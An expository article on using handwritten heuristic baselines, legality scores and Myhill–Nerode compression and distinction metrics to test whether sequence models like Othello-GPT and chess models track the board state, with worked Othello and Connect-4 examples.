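# Handcrafted heuristic baselines as a test of world-model claims in sequence models

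## The claim that sequence models contain world models, and the rival explanation

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Large language models, the best-known examples, predict tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Researchers also train much smaller sequence models on lists of game moves, turn-by-turn taxi directions and lines of computer code, and many of these models become very good at producing valid continuations. Some researchers conclude that such a model has formed a world model, an internal representation of the board, the street map or the program's memory. Others suspect that many simpler regularities are enough to explain its performance.

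A handcrafted heuristic baseline checks the first conclusion. A researcher writes explicit rules that use the same sequence as the model but never compute the full position, then scores them on the same task, data and metric. If the rules score nearly as well as the model, the model's score is weak evidence for a world model.

### Predicting the next move in Othello

Much of the debate concerns the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping an unbroken straight line of opposing discs (across, down or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips all the outflanked discs to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank anything misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs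 wins.

World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* include a sample opening that can serve as a running example. Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows from the top. At the start, White has discs on D4 and E5, and Black has discs on E4 and D5. Black plays C4 and flips the white disc on D4, which is now between black discs on C4 and E4. White replies C3 and flips D4 back, because it is now on the diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5. Black then has four legal moves: C2, D3, E6 and F5.

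A sequence model receives only the input history, which is all the tokens of the game so far, here "C4, C3". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model of this kind, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. (They used the mirror image of the starting position above, which only changes the names of the squares.) The model has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. For any history it outputs a probability for each token, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the move actually played more probable. The training data doesn't explicitly state that there is a board, that C3 is next to C4, or that discs have colours.

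The usual measure of success is the legality score, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is a permitted next token. Othello-GPT's score is close to perfect. This is striking because legality depends on facts that do not appear in the move history. For example, whether Black may play D3 depends on the colour of the disc on D4, which has changed twice in two moves. D4 is one of the four central squares occupied from the start, so it has no token and never appears in the history.

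### Surface statistics or a representation of the board

Li and colleagues contrast two explanations of such success. Describing them requires the concept of a state, meaning the facts about the underlying process that determine which continuations are possible. In Othello, the state is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines state formally with a finite automaton, which is a list of states plus a rule giving the next state for every state and token. Two different histories that reach the same state permit exactly the same continuations.

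One explanation is that the network computes something like the state and predicts from it. After "C4, C3", some of its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encode that D4 is white, and later layers use that fact to make D3 probable. A world model in this sense is a set of internal variables that represent the state and that the network uses to make predictions. In reinforcement learning, the phrase usually refers to an explicit simulator of what actions will do. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability research has recently converged on the representational sense, and that this has resolved part of the disagreement.

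The rival explanation is that the model has learned "surface statistics", Li and colleagues' term for a large collection of memorised correlations between tokens. These correlations can yield good predictions even though nothing in them corresponds to the process that generated the data. A model that relies on them may fail out of distribution, for example on sequences that differ from the training data in length or style of play.

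Surface statistics can be crude, such as which openings are common, or cleverer, such as heuristics. A heuristic is an explicit rule over the input history that often gives the right answer without working out the full state. In Othello, one such rule is that if the opponent has just played next to one of your own earlier moves, you play the square on the far side, in line with both. After "C4, C3", the rule gives Black the legal move C2 without any information about D4. After "C4, E3, F4, G3", White's last move is diagonally next to Black's F4, so the rule gives H2. That move is illegal because G3 flipped F4, leaving no black disc at the other end of the line. The rule relies on discs keeping the colour they had when played, which they often but not always do.

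*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues against what it calls the "String Statistics Strawman", the view that language models only track surface strings, as early models did by counting short runs of words. It points out that neural architectures can in principle implement rich generative systems. This is a good reply to the claim that Othello-GPT is a table of common openings, but a much weaker reply to the rival explanation that it uses heuristics like the far-side rule, which involves geometry and turn order.

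A network may also use a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate local rules that together produce an answer, rather than one short procedure. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a study of Othello-GPT in which student researchers reported such rules in individual neurons. One neuron's activation corresponded to the rule that B4 is empty if its token does not appear before A4 in the move history. Any one rule can be wrong, but the combined effect of the others usually corrects the error. The students took these rules to be how the network computes its encoding of the board, so the two explanations may be compatible, since a network might use heuristics to compute a readable internal board.

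### Why games, street maps and small programs

Nobody can write down the true state for a model trained on ordinary text. Kenneth Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, points out that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they would be looking for in a real language model. In Othello they know all of it, and a short script can compute the board from any move list. They also know the full state for taxi routes and short programs. In a taxi route, the state is the current intersection, and the permitted tokens are the directions in which a street leads away from it. In a program, the state is the current value of each variable. In these domains, researchers can therefore check every prediction and every supposed internal representation against the truth.

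The domains where a world model is easiest to verify may also be those where a sequence model can most easily do without one. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) warns that state-tracking tasks are often small or highly regular, so larger models can exploit task-specific shortcuts or memorise much of the problem, which hides failures to track the state.

### Three inferences that are easy to run together

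Li's essay uses a parable to separate the kinds of evidence for a world model. A crow outside a window cannot see the board but hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, it starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. Later, one of the friends finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. Finally, a friend rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. Each discovery supports a different argument that the crow has a world model, and each argument can fail for a different reason.

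**From good performance.** This is the weakest of the three. Vafa, Chen and colleagues give a counterexample using a variant of Connect-4 with seven columns, in which play continues until every column is full. A predictor that ignores the history and gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predicted move is valid in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, add the case of a program that plays back tic-tac-toe positions from a lookup table. The program is never wrong, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

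Trained networks show the same gap. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, and those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. Adversaries then played against each model, choosing legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. Every model sometimes replied illegally, and for most of them at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every game. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed for each sample of solar systems. They also suggest that Othello models, which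 have to predict only legal moves, may treat different boards alike when those boards have the same legal moves. When they trained models to output the board, the output was often wrong in places but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

Inferring from a model's predictions that it lacks a coherent world model also requires care. When researchers reconstructed a street map from a taxi model's predictions, the result was incoherent and looked little like Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that this result cannot settle whether the model's internal map is incoherent or the map is sound but the mechanisms that locate the model on it fail.

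**Evidence from a successful probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. In the running example, a probe for D4 takes the activations after "C4, C3" and should output "white". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg formalize this idea. Let *w* be the true situation, *x* the input it produces, *z* the activations and *y* the output, so that the network computes *z* = f₁(*x*) and *y* = f₂(*z*). The activations contain a world model if some simple function *g*, such as a good probe, recovers a simplified description of the situation, so that *g*(*z*) = φ(*w*).

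They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is already a simple function of the move list, so only the colours could meet the "learned" condition. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* also objects that a powerful probe may do the computation itself. If the activations were only a compressed copy of the moves, a strong enough classifier could still learn to work out the board from them.

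Even when a model encodes a fact, it may not use it to make its prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a language-model probe for true and false statements into features. Removing features that the probe shared with the model's own behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Balogh and Jelasity found something similar in chess. When they attacked the probe to induce illegal moves from models trained on the largest datasets, at least four in five of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the same activations, so the predictions went wrong even though the correct information was available. However, their probes read only the last layer, so they could have missed a board representation that the models used in earlier layers.

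Some of the evidence for world models comes from interventions, which are edits to a model's activations made to test whether its output changes to match. Suppose a researcher changes the activations after the moves "C4, C3" until the probe classifies D4 as black. On the altered board, D3 is no longer legal, while B2 and F6 become legal. If the model's predictions shift in the same way, the encoding of D4 contributes to them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this for 2,000 cases in Othello-GPT, and the new predictions averaged far less than one error per position when checked against the altered board. Half the cases were positions that no legal game can reach, which makes it hard to attribute the result to correlations memorised from real games.

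This is the strongest evidence of the three, but it has limits too. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), it supports the claim that the network has acquired a representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction, but calling this representation a world model does not by itself justify claiming that the network understands anything. A world model may also explain only part of a network's behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it possible that many networks combine one with miscellaneous heuristics.

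A heuristic baseline tests the inference from good performance to a world model. It measures how high a legality score can go without using the state, and so how much of the model's score needs a deeper explanation. It does not test whether an intervention worked. For probes, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) describes a related idea called a floor, which is the score that simple inputs already allow.

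### What the usual controls leave out

Researchers who report high legality scores compare the model with chance, meaning random or constant guesses, and with an untrained network of the same shape with random weights. An untrained Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move more than nine times in ten. Researchers also test the model on held-out sequences, which it never saw in training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model still made almost no illegal predictions on the test games, which rules out memorising whole games as the explanation.

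These controls exclude luck, the contribution of the architecture alone, and rote recall, but not heuristics. Random guesses and random weights do very badly at the task, so beating them shows only that the model learned something. Testing on held-out games does not rule out heuristics either, because a general rule carries over to new games just as knowledge of the board does. The far-side rule, for example, was never fitted to any game, so every game is held out for it.

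Simple hand-written baselines occasionally appear. Vafa, Chang and colleagues compared their orbit model with one predictor that repeats a planet's last position and another that always gives the average position for the orbit. Neither is a serious attempt at predicting orbits. The usual controls don't include a predictor that does the task well without having the state.

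## How a heuristic baseline is built and scored

To build a predictor that does well without access to the state, a researcher first decides what information its rules may use. Next, the researcher writes a series of increasingly strong rules, from a constant guess to a full simulator, and scores each one on the same test as the model, with the same metric. The choice of metric matters because some common metrics give a nearly perfect score to a predictor with no information about the state.

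### What the rules may read

The rules get the same input history as the model, in the same notation. Changing the notation can make a task much easier, as Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues found in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They wrote each chess move as a starting square and an ending square, so "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on F1 to B5. Given the starting square of the next move, a model trained on 15,000 games picked a legal ending square 74% of the time. Another model, whose moves also included a letter for the piece type, did so 87% of the time. A rule that used those letters would have an unfair advantage over a model that never saw them.

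The researcher may also limit how far back the rules look, and can limit the model in a similar way to measure how much the older moves help. Toshniwal and colleagues let one model attend only to the 50 most recent tokens, about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, this lowered its share of legal ending squares from 92.9% to 86.0%. The older moves probably help more than this difference suggests, since a transformer's layers can pass along information from beyond the 50 tokens.

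A person who writes rules for Othello can use the fact that C3 is next to C4, even though the model has to learn this from the data. The layout of the board is the same in every position, so knowing it doesn't reveal which discs are where. The rules can't use anything computed from the true position, such as a list of the discs that the last move flipped. They may use statistics from the training data, but the researcher has to settle those statistics, and the order in which the rules apply, before looking at the test results.

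### From a constant guess to a simulator

The weakest rule predicts the same token after every history. This is nearly useless in Othello, because players can fill each square only once, but it can be perfect in other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models on walks along a short line of positions, where the tokens mean "left", "right" and "stay", and a move is illegal only if it steps off an end of the line. With five positions, the top predictions of all their models were legal 100% of the time, which is the same score a predictor would get by always answering "stay".

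A slightly stronger rule predicts the most common token in the training data, or the most common one at that position in the sequence. An even stronger rule looks at the last few tokens. After "C4, C3", for example, it predicts the move that most often followed those two in the training games. This works well in openings, which recur across games, but badly once games have diverged.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared many rules of this kind with a transformer trained on simple children's stories. Each rule finds the places in the training data that match the recent tokens and counts what came next. A rule may also skip some tokens or treat them as wildcards, so that "the tired dog" matches "the brown dog". The best-matching rule agreed with the model's top prediction 30% of the time with one token of context and 78% of the time with seven.

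Nguyen got the 78% by picking the best-matching of 378 rules separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's output. He presents the result as a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation. A baseline's rule has to be chosen before seeing the model's output, so the 78% is not a baseline score. One fixed rule, which always used the longest run of recent tokens (up to seven) that occurred in the training data, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Choosing among those same runs in hindsight raised agreement by about nine points, to 65.6%.

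Nguyen also tracked this comparison during training. The model's predictions at first moved closer to the simple rules, then moved away from those with short contexts while still approaching those with six or seven tokens of context. Scoring a series of rules at several stages of training can show roughly when a model's predictions start to move away from each rule.

Local rules use the structure of the task as well as token counts. For example, the far-side rule for Othello looks only at the opponent's last move and the player's own earlier moves. Combined rules use many local rules together. A program could collect every square that some local rule suggests, remove those already played, and play the square with the most support. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report by student researchers, describes local rules they found in Othello-GPT. The students' best guess was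 that the model computes the board with these rules alone, although they couldn't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. A baseline with only one local rule would be a poor test of that hypothesis.

The last member of the series is the full simulator, which replays the game and reads the legal moves off the board. It computes the state, so it is not a heuristic, but no sharp line separates it from the heuristics before it. The far-side rule failed after "C4, E3, F4, G3" because it did not account for G3 flipping F4. A better rule could check whether G3 trapped F4 against another white disc, in this case the one on E5. That check depends on whether E5, white at the start, is still white, which depends on the moves in between. A program that works out what is on every square after every move is a full simulator.

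A reasonable way to separate heuristics from state tracking is to check how many of the facts that make up the state a rule computes, if any. A program that updates the colours of the four central squares and ignores the others tracks part of the state, and the researcher should say so. Otherwise, a high score for the "heuristic" would show only that tracking the board helps to predict legal moves, which is already accepted.

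The simulator is still worth running because it should score exactly 100% on legality, and anything less points to an error in the data or the scoring code. It also helps with metrics that require more than a legal move. In one test, Toshniwal and colleagues gave the model a type of piece and had it predict the starting square of the next piece to move. A random choice among the legal starting squares was correct 86.0% of the time and the best model 91.8%, so only about six points of the model's score required anything beyond the position and the rules of chess.

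### The share of performance recovered

Once the rules have scores, a researcher can ask how much of the model's performance each one accounts for. Let *h* be the score of the heuristic, *c* the score of chance and *m* the score of the model. The share recovered is

(*h* − *c*) / (*m* − *c*).

If chance scores 10%, the rule 70% and the model 90%, the rule recovers 60 of the model's 80 points above chance, or 75%. This share is 0% for a rule that scores at chance and 100% for one that matches the model.

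Interpretability researchers already use a measure of this form. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features. To see how much the rewriting loses, researchers put the rewritten activations back into the model and measure its prediction error, or loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the "loss recovered" as

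1 − (*L*ₐ − *L*ₘ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ),

where *L*ₘ is the loss of the intact model, *L*ₐ the loss with the rewritten activations, and *L*₀ the loss with those activations set to zero. This is equal to (*L*₀ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ), which is the same fraction as before, with zeroed activations in the role of chance.

Zeroed activations are a very low baseline. They damage a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

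The share a heuristic baseline recovers also depends on what counts as chance, so it means little unless the researcher specifies this. An untrained Othello-GPT is right less than one time in ten, so almost any sensible rule will recover a large share if that model is used as chance. The same rule would recover less if token frequencies were used instead. In the walk along five positions, a uniformly random guess is legal about 90% of the time, while the constant guess "stay" is always legal. If the constant guess is used as chance, *m* and *c* are equal and the share is undefined.

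When scores are close to 100%, the formula is misleading even with a sensible floor. Suppose chance scores 10%, a rule 99% and the model 99.99%. The rule recovers 0.89/0.8999, or 98.9%, of the model's performance. But it is wrong once in 100 positions and the model once in 10,000, so the rule makes 100 times as many errors. If errors were independent, the rule would complete a 60-move game without an illegal prediction 55% of the time, and the model 99.4%.

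Scores this high are common. Among the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained on their largest datasets, legality scores differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point (99.75% to 99.98%), but error rates differ by a factor of up to about twelve. The ratio of error rates, (1 − *h*)/(1 − *m*), is therefore worth reporting alongside the recovered share. Estimating this ratio requires a large test set, because a model that is right 99.99% of the time makes only about one error in 10,000 positions.

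Gao and colleagues prefer to express a loss as the amount of compute needed to train a model to that loss. A researcher could score a heuristic baseline in a similar way, by training models on datasets of different sizes and reporting how many games a model needs to outperform the rule, rather than reporting that the rule recovers 98.9% of the performance.

### How a blind guess can score 99.9%

The seven-column Connect-4 variant that Vafa, Chen and colleagues call cumulative Connect-4 is simple enough that one can calculate exactly what score a metric gives a model that doesn't track the board. Each column holds up to *n* discs. Disc colours never affect which moves are legal, so the state is just the number of discs in each of the seven columns. A move is legal if its column holds fewer than *n* discs.

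To find the legality score of the blind guesser, which gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every history, suppose that the test draws states uniformly, so that each column is equally likely to hold 0, 1, 2 or any other number of discs up to *n*. Only one of these *n* + 1 possibilities, a full column, makes the move illegal. Whichever column the guesser picks, its move is therefore legal with probability

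*n*/(*n* + 1).

The seven counts are independent, so the probability that all the columns are open is

(*n*/(*n* + 1))⁷.

For *n* = 6, the height of an ordinary Connect-4 board, the blind guess is legal with probability 0.857, and all columns are open with probability 0.34. For *n* = 1,000, the figures are 0.999 and 0.993. The blind guesser's score therefore approaches 1 as the columns get taller, even though the state becomes harder to know because the number of possible states grows from about 800,000 to about 10²¹.

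In positions from real games, the counts would have a different distribution and the scores would change. This is one reason to run every rule on the model's own test set instead of relying on a calculation like this one. A short program also need not be a heuristic. In this game, counting how often each column appears in the history gives the complete state, so the full simulator needs only a line or two of code.

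### Continuations that tell two states apart

The blind guesser does so well because most states permit the same next moves and differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal. Suppose two boards have columns that hold up to six discs, and the boards are identical except that column 1 holds two discs on board A and four on board B. If no column is full on either board, every column is a legal next move on both. Two more discs in column 1 would fill it on board B but not on board A, so the continuation "1, 1, 1" is legal only on A, while "1" and "1, 1" are legal on both.

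The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, generalises this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each group, so for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. But the shortest such continuation may be several tokens long, and a next-token test covers only continuations of length one.

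Vafa, Chen and colleagues use the theorem to define two sets. The Myhill–Nerode interior of a pair of states contains the continuations that are legal from both. The boundary contains the continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last token. For boards A and B, "1, 1" is in the interior, while "1, 1, 1" is in the boundary, as is "1, 5, 1, 1" if column 5 has room. "1, 1, 1, 5" is not in the boundary, because it becomes illegal on B before its last token. The boundary depends on the order of the pair. Everything legal on B is also legal on A, so the boundary from B to A is empty.

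A continuation can run for many tokens without revealing a difference between two boards. In one illustrated pair, both boards permit the same next moves, and the shortest continuation that separates them has four tokens. The longest continuations in the boundary have 30 tokens, and their first 29 are legal from both boards.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that if a model gets the whole set of legal next tokens right after every possible history, it has recovered the entire automaton, since every continuation is a chain of single steps. The blind guesser shows that a nearly perfect next-token score doesn't imply that a model has recovered the automaton even approximately.

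### Compression and distinction

The two metrics from Vafa, Chen and colleagues compare continuations of more than one token. Both metrics need a definition of which continuations a model accepts, because a trained network gives almost every token some small probability. The researchers count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold they set at 0.01.

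The compression metric tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state. Checking every continuation would take far too long, so in the taxi and Othello tests the researchers sample 30 that the model accepts after one history. If the model rejects any of them after the other history, the pair fails. The score is the average pass rate over many states.

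The distinction metric tests whether a model treats different states differently. Now the researcher picks two different states, with a history *s*₁ leading to the first and *s*₂ leading to the second. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right:

(boundary continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂) / (all boundary continuations).

Distinction precision instead measures the share of the model's own boundary that is actually legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

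The blind guesser gives every column a probability of about 0.14, well above the threshold, so it accepts every continuation after every history. To get credit for boards A and B, it would have to accept "1, 1, 1" after a history leading to A and reject it after a history leading to B. Because it never rejects a continuation, the numerator and the recall are zero for every pair of states, whether the columns are 6 discs high or 1,000.

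The blind guesser gets a perfect score on compression because it treats all histories alike, including any two that lead to the same state. Neither metric is much use without the other, which is why the later test by Vafa, Chang and colleagues has two parts. They train a model further on many small invented tasks, then check whether its answers agree for inputs with the same state and differ for inputs with different states. A model that gives every input the same answer passes the first check but fails the second.

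An untrained network is a poor baseline for compression scores. It scored zero in the Othello tests by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, so a model can beat it by a wide margin and still do worse than blind guessing.

Heuristics that depend on the order of moves can fail compression even when every prediction is legal. The Othello openings "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" lead to the same position, in which White has exactly two legal moves, C5 and E3. In the first opening, Black has just played D3, next to White's C3, so the far-side rule gives E3. In the second, Black has just played C4, so the rule gives C5. Both moves are legal, so both count as correct in the legality score. But if the rule accepts only the move it predicts, it fails compression because it accepts different continuations from the same position.

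Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is ad hoc, and it does affect the scores. For one taxi model, lowering it from 0.1 to one in a million raised compression from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. Researchers should therefore score the rule and the model at the same threshold, and try several thresholds. If a rule outputs a single move, they also have to decide which other moves it accepts.

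### How far each metric rewards ignorance

The table below gives the blind guesser's scores in cumulative Connect-4. The first three rows assume states drawn uniformly, and the log loss also assumes players choose at random among the open columns. For the fourth row, the game starts from an empty board and every move is drawn from the guesser.

| Metric | Blind guess, 6 discs high | Blind guess, 1,000 discs high | Predictor that knows the state |
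|---|---|---|---|
| One guess is legal | 0.857 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Legal set exactly right | 0.34 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Log loss above the minimum | 0.168 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Whole game with no illegal move | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 94 billion | Always |
| Compression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinction recall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The legality score is the easiest of these metrics to satisfy without the state, because a predictor needs only one permitted token and can often choose one that is permitted nearly everywhere. Requiring legality after every possible history doesn't always fix this. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid sequence that has a legal continuation, so a single illegal move proves that a model is unsound. They use this weaker criterion because, in theory, a model can't learn from examples alone to produce all the legal sequences and no others. But a predictor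 that always outputs "stay" is sound even though it doesn't track its position on the line, so soundness alone doesn't prove that a model has the state.

Recovering the full legal set is harder than predicting one legal move, especially if one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues use R-precision, which gives partial credit and so removes much of the difficulty. If a piece has five legal ending squares, R-precision is the share of the model's top five predictions that are legal. In cumulative Connect-4 with columns six discs high, a random ranking of the columns would have an average R-precision of 0.857, the same as the average accuracy of a single random guess.

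Scoring against the full set of legal moves can also understate how well a model tracks the board. The chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal ending square 97.7% of the time, but its R-precision was only 85.6%. They expected a gap because the training games contain moves that good players choose, so training on them does little to make a model rank a legal blunder above an illegal move. A handwritten rule that ignores move quality could beat such a model on R-precision without tracking the board any better. The comparison is fairer for models trained on random legal games, where every legal move is equally likely.

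Log loss, which takes the whole probability distribution into account, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next. In cumulative Connect-4, the blind guesser always has a loss of ln 7, or 1.946. A predictor that knows the state spreads its probability over the open columns only, which lowers the loss to 1.778 when the columns are 6 discs high but by only 0.001 when they are 1,000 high. On human games, a predictor can also lower its log loss by knowing which moves players prefer, so a low value needn't come from tracking the board.

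If a handwritten rule gives a token zero probability and that token comes next, the log loss is infinite. Nguyen had a similar problem because rules based on counts give most tokens zero probability. He­nce Nguyen used a bounded measure of distance between distributions instead. A researcher who wants to keep log loss can reserve a little probability for every token, and should choose the amount using training data.

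Blind guessing is much less likely to succeed when the test uses longer continuations. A blind guesser completes a legal game of cumulative Connect-4 only if its guesses happen to fill every column exactly, so taller columns now greatly reduce its chances. Length also affects the scores of trained models. One taxi model scored 100% on compression when the test used single tokens and 50% when it used full continuations.

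How often a model makes illegal moves also depends on who chooses its opponent's moves. Balogh and Jelasity started games from 1,000 openings and recorded how often each model made an illegal move before the game ended. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made one in 17% of games when it also chose the opponent's moves, with any illegal ones corrected. The rate rose to 67% against an opponent that played random legal moves, and to 97% against one that looked for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A heuristic baseline can play from the same openings. The random opponent gives the fairest comparison, because the one that provokes illegal replies bases its moves on the probabilities of the model it is facing.

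A heuristic and the model it is compared with must also pick their moves in the same way. In games where it supplied the opponent's moves, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move 29% of the time when it always played its top choice. It did so 62% of the time when it sampled from its four most probable tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A deterministic heuristic should be compared with the 29% figure.

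When a model outputs the state directly, researchers can score that state without using continuations. *Chess-World-Model* trains models to output the full chess position after every move, as 75 separate labels for the squares, castling rights, move counters and so on. An answer counts only if all 75 labels are right. A predictor that got each label right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole position right only 47% of the time. This metric is very strict, but it applies to models trained on the true positions, so it can't replace a test of models that have seen only moves.

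The choice of test games affected scores even under this strict metric. The benchmark includes human games and games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths. On the human games, scores largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters (adjustable weights). On the random games, differences between types of network persisted even in the largest models, which had about 43 million parameters. A baseline needs a score on both sets because human games repeat openings and familiar arrangements of pieces, which can help a heuristic as much as a model.

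## Othello: local rules against tracking the board

Researchers have studied Othello-GPT in more detail than most sequence models. They have counted its illegal moves, edited the board state that probes read from its activations, and traced some of the rules its neurons implement. Nobody appears to have published how often a handwritten rule picks legal moves in the same games, but the first few moves are simple enough to work through by hand.

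### How often Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million random games and another on roughly 112,000 championship games, in which people were playing to win. On new games of the same kind, the random-game model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship model's 5.17%. An untrained copy's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time.

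Garg ran the released random-game model on 1,000 fresh games and counted 34 illegal top predictions in 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. Immediately after a pass, when a player with no legal move misses a turn, the error rate was 1.33%, about 20 times as high. The move list does not mark passes, so to detect one, a model has to work out that the player had no legal move, which takes knowledge of the whole board. A handwritten rule that assumes the players always alternate will also swap them from that point on.

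Othello-GPT can rank a legal move first and still give illegal moves some of the remaining probability. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured that probability over 1,000 games and found that it grew as the games went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The paper also sorted illegal moves by type of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to outflank anything, or making a move that only the opponent could legally make. It would be useful to sort a heuristic baseline's errors the same way. If the baseline and the model had similar legality scores but differed in which violations they made at each stage of the game, the baseline would be a poor explanation of the model.

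The championship model may be further from tracking the board than its 5.17% suggests. Cao and colleagues cite a test by Vafa and colleagues in which this model predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

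Li and colleagues also tested whether the random-game model had memorised its training games. It could not have memorised every position, because Othello has about 10²⁸ legal positions, according to *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and 20 million games contain at most 1.2 billion. But it could still have memorised common stretches of play. They retrained the model without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on the ordinary test games was 0.02%.

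This rules out recall of whole games but not general local rules, which apply whatever the opening. The test also withholds move sequences rather than positions. Games with different first moves can reach the same board, as in the earlier example of "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4", so the model may have seen some of the test boards in training through other move sequences.

### Five rules and four positions

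A series of handwritten rules for Othello can start with one that plays on any empty square. The neighbour rule is a little stronger and plays on any empty square next to a disc of either colour. The no-flip rule colours each disc by who played it, leaves the four central discs in their starting colours, and plays any move that would be legal on the resulting board. The last-flip rule takes the no-flip board from before the latest move and carries out only that move's flips. Full simulation carries out every flip in order.

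The table applies these rules to the first four positions of the running example. Each entry is the number of legal moves among the squares a rule suggests.

| Rule | Start | After C4 | After C4, C3 | After C4, C3, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any empty square | 4 of 60 | 3 of 59 | 4 of 58 | 2 of 57 |
| Neighbour rule | 4 of 12 | 3 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| No-flip rule | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
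| Last-flip rule | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Full simulation | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The neighbour rule ignores disc colour, and at the first move it narrows the 60 empty squares to 12. A random choice among those 12 is legal one time in three, compared with one in 15 for a random empty square. The rule gets worse over these four positions because the number of squares next to a disc grows while the number of legal moves does not.

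The no-flip rule fails at White's first move. Black's C4 has flipped D4, so Black has C4, D4, E4 and D5, and White has only E5. White's legal moves are C3, C5 and E3. On the no-flip board, D4 is still white, so the rule wrongly allows B4, F4 and D6, each of which seems to trap one black disc against D4. The rule also excludes C3, the move White actually plays, because C3 is legal only if D4 is black. Of the five moves the rule allows, only C5 and E3 are legal, so a random choice among them is legal 40% of the time. Black's four possible first moves are symmetrical, so the same failure occurs at the second move of every game.

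One move later, White's C3 flips D4 back to its starting colour, so the no-flip rule's board matches the real one again.

The last-flip rule gets all four positions right, although it ignores every flip before the latest move. Its first errors come soon afterwards. After "C4, E3, F4, G3", it correctly turns F4 white, the flip that made the far-side rule fail. But it leaves out an earlier flip, when C4 turned D4 black at the start of the game. With D4 still counted as white, a black disc on D3 would seem to trap it against D5, so the rule lists D3, which is illegal. The other four moves it lists (E2, E6, F5 and G4) are legal. A rule that applied the flips from the last two or three moves might do better, but it would have to simulate more of the game.

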